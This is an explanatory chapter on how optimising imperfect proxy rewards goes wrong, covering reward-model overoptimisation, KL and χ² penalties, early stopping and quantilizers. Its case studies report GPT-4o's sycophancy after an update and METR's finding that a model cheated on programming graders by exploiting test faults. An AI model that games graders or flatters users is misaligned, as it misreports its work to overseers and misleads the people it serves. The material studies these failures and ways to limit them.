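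Omitting an attribute from a proxy is an extreme form of misweighting, because it gives that attribute zero weight and overvalues everything else relative to it. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed an agent that optimises some of the attributes people care about and ignores the rest. People want more of every attribute, but improving any of them uses limited resources. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the agent could reduce it further and use the freed resources to improve something the proxy counts.

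Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates this with happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can fall below 0, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. True utility is x + y, but the proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 3 of each, an agent could take this path:

| Happiness (proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
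| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the agent uses spare resources, and true utility rises. After that, it has to give up beauty to gain happiness, and each unit of beauty it gives up adds less happiness than the one before, down to only 0.08 units for the last. The best possible state has about 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64.

A proxy can omit an attribute without causing harm. In another of Neth's examples, the budget requires x + y to be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. A unit of either attribute uses the same amount of the budget, but a unit of y is worth twice as much. Putting the whole budget into y therefore maximizes both true utility and the proxy, even though the proxy overvalues y relative to x as much as any proxy could.

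The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that whenever a simple metric replaces a person's richer values, which he calls value capture, something goes wrong because the metric distorts those values. For example, someone who cares about health and starts following a step counter may lose sight of sleep and friendship. Neth agrees that there is a problem in these cases but thinks distortion can't fully explain it. Every proxy leaves something out by definition, and a person may still do better with a step count than with a notion of health too complicated to act on. He therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

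Neth and Nguyen disagree less than they seem to, because Neth's true utility function can contain anything of value, so it could include living by values that one has not simplified. The loss Nguyen complains of would then be one of a proxy's drawbacks, to be weighed against its benefits. Someone who thinks such a loss can't be weighed against better health would reject this resolution.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, that roughly requires that no attribute can rise or fall without limit unless the agent exceeds its budget or true utility drops below any given level. They proved that under this condition, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute can push true utility below any level, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If beauty could fall to −10 in the example, the agent would let it fall that far to gain another 0.07 units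 of happiness, and true utility would end at about −5.7.

Neth finds this condition too weak because the omitted attribute may not be able to fall that far. For example, an agent that starts with 2 of each attribute has a true utility of 4 and ends with 4.25, so optimising the proxy leaves things slightly better. Neth also finds the condition too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. If true utility is compressed into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of any two states, compactness fails, but the agent still sacrifices beauty for happiness exactly as before.

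Neth's alternative, Balance, assumes that the omitted attributes are not all at their minimum in the states with the highest true utility. A good life contains at least some beauty, for instance. Since optimising the proxy drives all of them to their minimum, it can't end in one of the best states. This argument doesn't depend on how bad things could get, and it needs only the order of the states, not a numerical scale. By itself, it doesn't show that the agent ends up worse off than it began. The agent that goes from 4 to 4.25 has gained, but it has still pursued happiness to excess because it could have reached 6.64.

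## Overvalued features in the training of language models

Developers of language models mostly let a reward model learn how much weight to give each feature of an answer, rather than choosing the weights themselves. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. It can predict their choices well and still overvalue a feature, such as length, that only accompanied the better answers. Training a language model on those scores then makes the feature more common in its answers.

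### How a reward model comes to pay for length

When a reward model learns from comparisons, only the difference between the two scores matters. Suppose, to simplify, that answers have just two features, information and length. In every pair that people compare, the better answer contains one more unit of information and is one unit longer. Three reward functions then fit the choices equally well:

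- information alone;
- length alone;
- half of information plus half of length.

All three score the better answer 1 point higher, but they score padding differently. The third gives 2 points for four units of length that add no information, but only 1 point for a unit of information that takes a unit of length to convey.

Only pairs of answers in which the longer one is no more informative can distinguish a reward for length from a reward for informativeness. If there are too few such pairs, which reward a network learns depends partly on which feature is easier to learn. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models, and models that stayed closer to their starting point, relied more heavily on simple features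 such as length. Adding a correction for length to the training objective did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes two ways in which a preference for length can mislead. Longer answers may be better within the range that people compared, but not beyond it. Or length and quality may both result from informativeness, in which case lengthening an answer doesn't improve it. In other experiments, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen optimised models write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

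Agreement and confidence can enter the reward in another way, through the raters' own preferences. A person who can't check an answer may choose the one that sounds more certain, and people may like it when a model agrees with them. The reward model then predicts their choices correctly, and the error is in the choices themselves. Collecting more varied pairs could separate length from information, but it wouldn't remove a preference that the raters have. Unlike a rewarded means in conflation, the preferred feature doesn't need to lead to anything good.

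### How training multiplies a small error

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the proxy reward for an answer into two parts:

r̂ = αq + (1 − α)s.

Here q is the probability that the answer is truly acceptable, s is its score on a spurious feature, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. At α = 0.6, the reward gives 60% of the weight to acceptability and 40% to the spurious feature.

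What training does with this reward depends on how far it moves the model from its starting point. The usual measure is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL = the sum over all answers z of π(z) × log(π(z)/π₀(z)),

where π₀(z) is the probability that the starting model gives answer z, and π(z) is the probability after training. The divergence is zero if no probability has changed, and it grows as the model concentrates on answers that used to be rare. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gives an answer that once had a 2% chance has moved log 50, or about 3.9 nats. KL divergence isn't a distance in the strict sense, because swapping the two models changes the result.

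In the version of training that Gans analyses, the model maximises its average reward minus λ times the KL divergence. The best policy then has a simple form:

π(z) ∝ π₀(z) × e^(r̂(z)/λ).

A small λ lets the model move far in pursuit of reward. If two answers are equally acceptable but one scores 0.5 higher on the spurious feature, that answer's reward is 0.2 higher at α = 0.6. With the same error in the reward model, training multiplies the odds of choosing that answer over the other by e², or about 7, when λ is 0.1, and by e⁴, or about 55, when λ is 0.05.

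Gans gives an example with three possible answers and α at 0.6:

| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptability (q) | Spurious score (s) | Proxy reward (r̂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy looks good at the start. Across the starting model's answers, its correlation with true acceptability is 0.88, because the third answer is so rare. The formula shows what happens as λ shrinks:

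| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of the third answer | Average proxy reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Training first moves probability from the second answer to the first, which improves both rewards. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, training can raise the proxy reward further only by replacing the first answer with the third. The proxy reward then rises by less than 0.03, while true acceptability falls by more than half.

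The collapse occurs because the third answer's reward is just 0.02 higher than the first's. If the third answer's spurious score were 0.9 instead of 1, its reward would be 0.60. Training would then settle on the first answer, and true acceptability would rise to 0.9. An α above about 0.615 would have the same effect. Once training settles on a single answer, the overvalued feature matters only if it has given a bad answer a higher reward than the best one, as in the earlier choice among three jobs. Gans also proves that if the reward equals true acceptability, this kind of training can't lower average acceptability.

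### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models in 2022. Asking people to judge thousands of optimised answers would have been expensive, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels.

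They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

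- best-of-n: d(a − bd);
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. In both formulas, a sets the initial gain and b sets how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 answers, with a gain of 1. The gain would fall to zero by 16 nats.

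Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and smaller declines. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance.

More surprisingly, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a language model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Pan and colleagues had found that more capable agents sometimes exploited faulty rewards when weaker ones didn't. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warned that models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately might not follow the curves they had fitted.

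Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain why the gold score fell. If the error were simple independent noise, like the luck in the employer's test scores, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where features such as length no longer indicate quality. This is their interpretation; they didn't measure which features the optimised answers had in excess.

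Their formula also suggests that collecting new comparisons as the model changes would help. If training proceeds in k equal stretches, with a new proxy for each, the gold score should be higher by bd × log k than with a single proxy throughout. This assumes that a and b stay the same each time, which the researchers did not test.

As in Coste's experiments with ensembles, any bias toward long answers that the gold model shared with the proxies would have looked like a real improvement. The curves measure the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want, which is where a preference for agreement would appear.

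### Later revisions of the curves

The 2024 work on direct training found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits when there is no separate proxy. It used GPT-4's judgements of which answers were better as the true reward. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. The data therefore support the rise and fall in true reward more firmly than any one exact curve.

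Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If training may move at most K nats from the starting model and M comparisons are available, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, and p is the share of all answers that could serve as a reply to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, moving further raises the ceiling. Once the data term is smaller, moving further can't raise it. The sensible limit on K is therefore roughly log(pM), and going further risks overoptimisation.

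Because of the logarithm, the ceiling rises slowly with more data. With σ and p both at 1 and no limit on K, it is about 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million, an increase of 38%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. It also held when they added noise to the labels, and it held for best-of-n and for a method that shifts the model's probabilities towards answers with high rewards.

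The new rule supplements the older curves. It gives a ceiling that levels off, so it doesn't predict how much the true reward falls when training goes too far. The proof includes cases where the gain stays within a constant factor of the ceiling however large K is, so the true reward doesn't have to fall. The theory also treats the value of each answer as independent of the others, which fits an agent choosing among noisy estimates better than it fits a reward model that overvalues every long answer.

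### What would show that a reward caused a behaviour

Gao and colleagues could attribute the decline to their proxies because they changed the proxy and kept the rest of the set-up fixed. Outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial model. If such a model flatters its users, it may have learnt this from a reward, or it may be imitating text in its training data or following badly worded instructions.

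A reward is a possible cause of a model's excessive behaviour only if it overvalues that behaviour. Researchers can check this by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in that behaviour. Suppose adding empty sentences raises an answer's score by 0.3, while correcting a factual error raises it by 0.2. If users need the correction and get nothing from the padding, the reward overstates the padding's value. High scores for long answers in general would be much weaker evidence, since longer answers often contain more useful information.

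Timing can help show whether a model's habit comes from reward or imitation. A habit copied from text should already appear before reinforcement learning starts, whereas a habit that comes from the reward should grow during it. The best evidence would come from training several copies of the same model on the same prompts, with the bonus for the feature removed in one copy and doubled in another. If the behaviour falls and rises with the bonus, the reward is a cause. The copies must start from before the habit formed, because removing a bonus later doesn't necessarily make a model unlearn the behaviour it rewarded.

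Instructions are harder to rule out as a cause. If a clear instruction stops the behaviour, the original wording may have caused it, but an instruction can also suppress a habit that a reward created. Researchers therefore need to vary the reward and the instructions separately.

### Agreement in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

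OpenAI trains its language models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is informative because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

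Changing the weights of reward signals can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one, even if each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives the frank answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the frank answer scores 0.86 and the flattering one 0.63. If each has 50%, the frank answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.75. The order switches when the main signal's weight falls below about 57%.

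OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward, so it was a poor way to find out that the reward overvalued agreement. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

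OpenAI had promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, to refine its training methods and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the fuller account, it said it would also change its release process by testing for sycophancy before release, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and letting some users volunteer to try new versions early. It added that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the measurements looked good.

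The explanation is plausible and comes from the people with access to the training records, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no comparison between versions trained with and without the new signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The account therefore doesn't show how much of the change in the model's behavior came from users' ratings.

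### Creature metaphors

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit mainly to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles that users could select. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

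That difference could have come from the instructions, which told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI therefore examined the reward itself by comparing answers the model produced during training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher. The matched answers could have differed in other ways, and OpenAI didn't publish the size of the bonus, but this is much more direct evidence than the company offered for GPT-4o.

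The habit also spread to situations where the model did not earn the reward. As mentions of the creatures increased in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI then found many answers that mentioned the creatures in the example data used to train GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The reward probably created the habit, and later models could then pick it up by copying earlier ones.

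OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often once the personality was gone, but this doesn't show how much the reward contributed, since the playful instructions disappeared at the same time. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it instructed the model not to use such words when working as a coding assistant.

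A single goblin in an answer may be charming, as OpenAI notes, but repeated goblins grate. A reward that scores each answer separately can't account for how many goblins the user has already seen. It could value the first one correctly and still produce far too many, just as a reward that gives the same amount for every glass of water could lead an agent to drink too much.

### Passing the grader

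In programming tasks, the proxy is often an automatic grader, which a model can sometimes pass without doing the work. METR (2026), which tests AI models independently of their developers, encountered this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

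The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The figures differ so much because the success rate depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks, solves 30 honestly, cheats on 40 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If METR left out the 40 cheating attempts, the rate would be 30 out of 60, or 50%. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks could lie beyond it under the first method, well within it under the second or exactly on it under the third.

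METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

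If the true reward is for finishing the task, a grader that gives full marks for cheating overstates the value of cheating by definition. The results also show that the model often did what the grader would reward even when the task ruled it out, though they don't show why. Being rewarded for passing graders during training might well lead a model to behave this way, but METR did not vary the training reward, and it says that the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

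### Gambling without a training reward

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) looked for something closer to compulsive pursuit. Six language models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, each started with $100 and played a simulated slot machine. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so a $10 bet returned $9 on average and the best decision was not to play.

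Each model played 3,200 games, 50 for each combination of two betting rules and 32 versions of the prompt. One rule fixed every bet at $10, and the other let the model bet anything from $5 to $100. The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games with fixed bets and in 5% to 72% of games when they could choose the amount.

Larger bets alone would cause more bankruptcies, so Lee and colleagues ran a second comparison with three of the models. One group of games used a fixed stake, and in the other the model could bet any amount up to that stake. Bankruptcy was still 7 to 45 percentage points more common when the model could choose. Further games with Llama 3.1 8B suggested that the important freedom was being able to choose again after each result:

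| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| $70 every time | 2% |
| The model picks one stake of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new stake of up to $70 each round | 85% |
| The model picks a new stake of up to its whole balance each round | 80% |

With a fixed stake the model usually stopped after its first loss, while with a new choice each round it played about 16 rounds.

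In another task, models could take a safe exit or choose among three investments that all lost money on average. Asking the models to set their own profit goals nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. It also made them much more likely to raise their target during play, which they did in almost half of the games. Telling them to maximise their final balance had no such effect on bankruptcy.

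The study shows that betting rules and prompts can produce behaviour in language models that resembles a gambling problem. It provides almost no evidence about overstated rewards, because the researchers never varied a training reward and the dollars were only numbers in a prompt. Overvaluing money also wouldn't explain the behaviour, since a model that cared only about money and reasoned correctly would have refused to bet. When the researchers explicitly told models to maximise expected value, the gap between fixed and variable betting narrowed, so unclear instructions or poor reasoning probably explain part of that gap.

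Lee and colleagues also tested for imitation by showing models an example game in which the player kept raising the stakes. The example increased bankruptcy in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. This result counts against simple copying from the prompt, but not against imitation of the many stories about gamblers that may be in a model's pretraining data.

The researchers could inspect the internal workings of two models, and compared their activity before unusually bold bets with their activity before cautious ones. Adding the difference to the models' internal state made them bet more, and removing it made them bet less. The experiment shows that something inside the models influences the size of a bet, but it can't show whether pretraining or a later reward put it there. Running the same games on versions of a model saved before and after its reinforcement learning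 would be a first step towards finding out.

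## Limiting how hard a proxy is pursued

A developer who knows what is wrong with a reward can correct it, for instance with potential shaping, a cap or a pessimistic estimate. Often, though, the developer knows only that the reward is imperfect. They can then leave the proxy unchanged and limit how far the agent pursues it. This can work because moderate optimisation often raises the true reward even where further optimisation would lower it, as in Gao and colleagues' curves.

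### Early stopping

When an agent divided ten hours between activities A and B, the true reward rose until the agent ran out of idle hours, then fell as it exchanged B for A. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping at such a turn. The designer doesn't need to know the true reward, only an upper limit θ on the angle between its direction and the proxy's. Training should stop once

gain in proxy reward per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction,

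where distance is how far the agent's behaviour moves on the map of hours or, in general, of how often it takes each action in each state.

In the example, the proxy's weights are 3 and 2, so its length is √(3² + 2²), or 3.61. While the agent has idle hours, it moves straight along the proxy's direction and gains 3.61 in proxy reward per unit of distance. After that, each hour it shifts from B to A adds 1 to the proxy reward and moves it √2 units across the map, a gain of 0.71 per unit. With θ at 23 degrees, just above the actual angle, the threshold is 1.41. Because 0.71 is below this threshold, the agent stops at 6 hours of A and 4 of B, with a true reward of 24. Continued training would have lowered the true reward to 20.

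The rule guarantees that no true reward within the allowed angle falls during training. It is pessimistic, because it stops as soon as any one of those possible rewards would fall. Suppose an hour of A were actually worth 5 and an hour of B worth 1. This direction is also within 23 degrees of the proxy, but on the other side. Stopping at 6 hours of A and 4 of B would then earn 34, while continuing would earn 50.

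Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same set of about 30,000 small experiments in which they had measured how often proxies fail. It prevented every drop in true reward, though most of the experiments had shown no drop without it. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment, though less where the angle was small.

The guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates the angle θ. In the ten-hour example, any θ below about 11 degrees puts the threshold under 0.71, so the agent trains to the end. A designer might estimate θ from the amount of data behind a learnt reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. The rule also requires knowing how often the agent takes each action in each state. In a large environment, the designer can only approximate these frequencies from many sample runs.

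### KL penalties

Developers usually train language models with the objective that Gans analysed, the average proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t above 0, so enormous errors, though rare, can still be frequent enough for the penalty to fail.

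Suppose the starting model's proxy reward exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³. A new policy behaves in the same way, except that it raises the chance of an output scoring above some threshold t to 1/√t:

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t before | Chance after | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 150 | 0.22 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 |
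| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

The gain grows without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero, so no value of λ is large enough to prevent this. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change it. A language model following the policy in the last row would give a worthless answer once in every 10,000 answers and otherwise answer as it did before training. It would earn a huge proxy reward without being any more useful to its users.

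With light-tailed errors, a small divergence can produce only a small gain. If the proxy reward follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of K nats raises its average by at most √(2K). The 0.0045 nats in the last row would then raise it by less than 0.1.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty increases the true reward the model earns, and this increase has no upper limit if the true reward has none. For example, if the true reward and the error are both standard normal, the best policy under a penalty with weight λ raises the average of each by 1/λ, so half of the gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward.

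Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the true reward is standard normal and the error has a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward. Even so, the outputs with the very highest scores are mostly mediocre ones with lucky errors, and stricter selection doesn't raise the average true reward without limit. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0, though the stated figures imply 1.

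Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether rewards have light or heavy tails in practice. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by more than 13 nats, while raising its average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, though a stronger search might find strings that are worse in this respect.

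Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, which light tails don't explain. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in Gao's reward models depended on the true reward, so answers that exploited an error also tended to be bad. If so, the KL penalty can't be the only reason training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

The theorem also proves only that the harmful policies exist. Training would have to find outputs with enormous scores before it could favour those policies. A bounded reward rules them out but can introduce a new error. A trading agent whose reward is bounded, for instance, has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

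### Penalties on the states an agent visits

The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies take in the same state, but small differences in action can add up to large differences in where an agent ends up. Suppose one walker steps left or right with equal probability, and another steps right 55% of the time. The penalty for the second is only 0.005 nats per step. After 10,000 steps, the second walker is on average 1,000 steps to the right, which is ten times the standard deviation of the first walker's position.

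In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan therefore compare how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = the average of (new frequency / old frequency) − 1, over what the new policy does.

If an agent visits a state 100 times as often as the base policy did, χ² divergence uses the ratio itself, 100, whereas KL divergence uses its logarithm, 4.6. This difference is enough to rule out the heavy-tailed policies above. The policy in the last row of the table has a χ² divergence of about 10¹⁶.

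The agent maximises its proxy reward minus λ√χ². The penalty comes from a bound on the true reward. If ρ is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations under that policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)).

With ρ at 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.19. If the agent needs a χ² of 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.25, which no longer rules out a loss. The bound assumes that the agent does only things the base policy sometimes did. There may also be no policy that makes the right-hand side positive. A designer who overestimates ρ will set the penalty too low.

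The experiments used simulators of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose, together with a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. On the grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. A second network estimated how far the agent's visits had departed from the base policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

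| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

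Every penalty prevented the collapse. In the glucose task, though, the penalty on actions gave no improvement over the base policy, because slightly smaller insulin doses were enough to push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty on visits achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but only 11% in the pandemic task, so staying near the base policy may mean giving up most of the possible improvement.

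These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers picked using the true reward. A designer without the true reward couldn't do that. But penalties on visits worked across a wider range of strengths, so a poor guess does less harm.

For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalties on actions and visits are the same, because the whole reply counts as one action. In that setting, χ² did slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81, from a base of 16.37), with a larger reward model used in place of the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues expect action and visit penalties to diverge for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

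### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to a maximising agent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what human traders do. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks an action at random from that fraction, in proportion to the original probabilities.

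Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), never negative, that the proxy leaves out. If D(a) is the action's probability under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer chooses it with probability D(a)/q if it is in the top fraction and never otherwise. Its expected cost is therefore

the sum of (D(a)/q) × c(a) over the top fraction ≤ (1/q) × the expected cost under D.

With q at 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. It reaches that limit only if all the costly actions are in the top tenth. A smaller q brings a higher proxy reward and a weaker guarantee. The next table assumes that proxy rewards are normally distributed and that the trusted distribution causes a disaster once in 10,000 decisions:

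| q | Average proxy reward (standard deviations above the mean) | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10% |

If the disastrous action has the highest proxy reward, a maximiser chooses it every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the quantilizer to someone picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. The pick is probably safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple.

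The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) defends using human behaviour as the trusted distribution because people may forget to mention some failures in a reward function, but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. The harms missing from the proxy should then be rare in human behaviour. This reasoning is weaker for harms that people often cause without noticing. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from.

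Long sequences of decisions are a further problem. Suppose a disaster requires six unusual steps in a row, each of which people take 10% of the time, so that people cause it once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 to each step separately could cause it every time, if each step has the highest proxy reward. Applying the rule once to whole plans makes the disaster at most ten times as likely as it is with people, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans.

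There is also no obvious value for q. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold of its quantilising agent as given, and leaves open when an agent could set it for itself as it learns. Making q very small is riskier and may be useless. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the true reward of the selected outputs falls back to the average as selection becomes stricter.

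The encyclopaedia-style entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and Forethought considers how to train one an open problem. But for single answers, best-of-n sampling gives the same protection. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n that the model writes, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as it would be if the model wrote just one. With n at 10, the expected hidden harm is again at most ten times that of a single sample. How to get the same guarantee for an agent that acts over a long period remains unsolved.

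### Do capable systems need a general limit?

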